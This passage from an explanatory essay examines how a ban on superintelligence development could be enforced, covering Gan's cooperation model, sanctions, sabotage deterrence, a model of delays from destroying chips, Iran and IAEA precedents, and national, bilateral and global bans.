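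The exact dates are only illustrations. Gan chose the points, the cost of monitoring and a fixed 12-month window for a violation by the leader, and writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The lead and catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements. The game also leaves out false alarms. It treats being overtaken at the old frontier as a decisive loss, even though the leader still reaches the next milestone first in the same model.

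The threat to restart must also be believable. In the main example, a race carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. When Gan instead uses the 80 percent risk from the underlying scenario, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than join the race. Once safety research has lowered the risk, the threat becomes believable, and cooperation works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28 percent risk, the pause is worth so little that cooperation fails almost immediately. The relation between a shorter window and more monitoring is much more reliable than any of these dates.

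### What governments can do after a finding

Inspection is the mildest response, and it can be quick when the suspected country agrees. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and IAEA inspectors planned to visit the next day. But inspectors can only establish facts. Sam Altman and others have suggested the IAEA as a model for AI, according to Lawfare. Brundage likes the idea but points out that Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the agency's main conclusions about it.

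Sanctions can start quickly if governments agree on the procedure beforehand. France, Germany and Britain triggered the return of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions took effect a month later. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Program and U.N. Sanctions Reimposition* (2025) describes a failed American attempt in 2020. Sanctions take longer to change a government's behaviour, if they change it at all. They could hold back an AI project that still needed foreign chips, but they would do little to stop one that already had its hardware and was months from finishing.

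In Gan's game, a country responds to a violation by resuming development, which requires neither the violator's consent nor an attack. But resuming ends the ban, and only a country that has kept its chips, staff and models ready can do it. Destroying weights and dispersing teams would slow a cheat's rebuild but also slow the honest country's restart. In Gan's example, a two-month delay makes cooperation end eight months earlier. A country that never had a frontier programme can't use this response.

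The harshest option is to sabotage the project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that powerful states will do this to any rival that seems close to dominating the others through AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat alone could deter most projects and that strikes would probably be unnecessary.

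They expect states to break voluntary moratoriums unless there is verification and a threat of force. They also think the threat could make inspection easier to negotiate, since a state would have a reason to show that its data centres were doing harmless work. The standoff is meant to give states time and a motive to agree on something better, not to last for decades.

### How much time sabotage would buy

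A model published in July 2026 estimates how far the destruction of computing power would set back American or Chinese progress towards superintelligence. It compares a forecast of each country's chips and methods with versions in which an attacker destroys existing data centres, the factories that make new chips, or both. Across the scenarios, an attack delays a determined state by roughly one to five years, but never by more than three if it comes in the last year before superintelligence.

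Destroying even 90 percent of a country's existing chips does little to delay its AI development, because each year's new chips outnumber those of the year before. Stopping chip production causes a much longer delay, but mainly if it happens early, before anyone has strong evidence that an attack is needed. The attacked country can also nearly cancel the effect of some large attacks by giving 90 percent of its surviving chips to its leading developer.

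The model describes a country racing towards a new capability while its supply of chips grows rapidly. If a ban already controlled chip production, lost chips would be harder to replace, so the same damage might cause a longer delay. The model also assumes the victim keeps building on schedule, which it might not be able to do if the attack frightened investors and insurers. However, a covert project to rebuild an old capability may need so few chips that the attacker never finds them all.

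These results weaken the argument for deterrence by sabotage but don't refute it. The strategy Hendrycks and colleagues propose works if the threat is frightening enough that nobody tests it, and even a one-year delay might be enough if a rival would use it to get ahead. But a serious attack would have to hit dozens of sites in a country with nuclear weapons. This would be much harder for China to do to the United States than for the United States to do to China, so the deterrence might not be mutual. The country attacked would also have good reason to move its work into protected military sites and speed it up.

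Iran offers some evidence about how force affects inspections. The bombing began on the day inspectors were due at the Isfahan plant. In November 2026, the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran told the agency that talks about monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" later that month.

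Force may still have produced some concessions. In June 2026, after a second round of strikes, Iran and the United States reached a memorandum that called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for a sanctions waiver, according to the Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). But five months later inspectors still couldn't visit the bombed sites. So far, the strikes have made it harder to know how long Iran would need to build a bomb, and an agreement based on breakout time depends on knowing that.

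### National, bilateral and global bans

A national ban is the easiest kind to enforce at home because the government can send auditors into a company, cut its power or prosecute its managers. It could therefore act within weeks of finding a violation. It has no such authority over foreign developers, who would not be breaking any rule. Its only safeguard against them is to resume development before they catch up, which in Gan's example limits the halt to 12 months.

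In the same example, a year-long halt by the leader alone reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent, and a year-long halt by both countries reduces it to 27 percent. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer halt. A two-year halt by both countries reduces the risk to 7 percent. This assumes that the first country to reach the final milestone also ends the danger from the other's AI. If it doesn't, the risk with a two-year halt is 79 percent.

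To enforce a bilateral ban, each country must be able to detect violations in the other. AI Frontiers argues that the United States and China could start without futuristic technology, by giving auditors comprehensive access to each other's major AI companies. That should expose a company that quietly resumed training, but it would do less to find a secret government project. An article in War on the Rocks warns that disagreement over inspections can narrow a treaty. Negotiators once failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests, which needed intrusive inspections. An AI treaty could similarly cover big data centres but not small ones.

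If other countries carried on, a bilateral ban might be effective for only a couple of years, even if both governments kept to it. That is how long Scher and colleagues allow for the next closest developer to catch up. The two governments could extend that time by restricting chip exports or bringing other countries into the agreement.

A global ban would make the work illegal everywhere and let inspectors track new chips in every country. Most violators would then be companies, small groups or weaker states, and a coalition could cut off their supplies or seize their hardware once it found them. The hardest cases would be the smallest groups, which inspectors might never detect, and the United States and China, which nobody could force to stop. Like a bilateral treaty, a global one would still rely on each of those two threatening to resume its own programme or attack if the other broke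 the ban.
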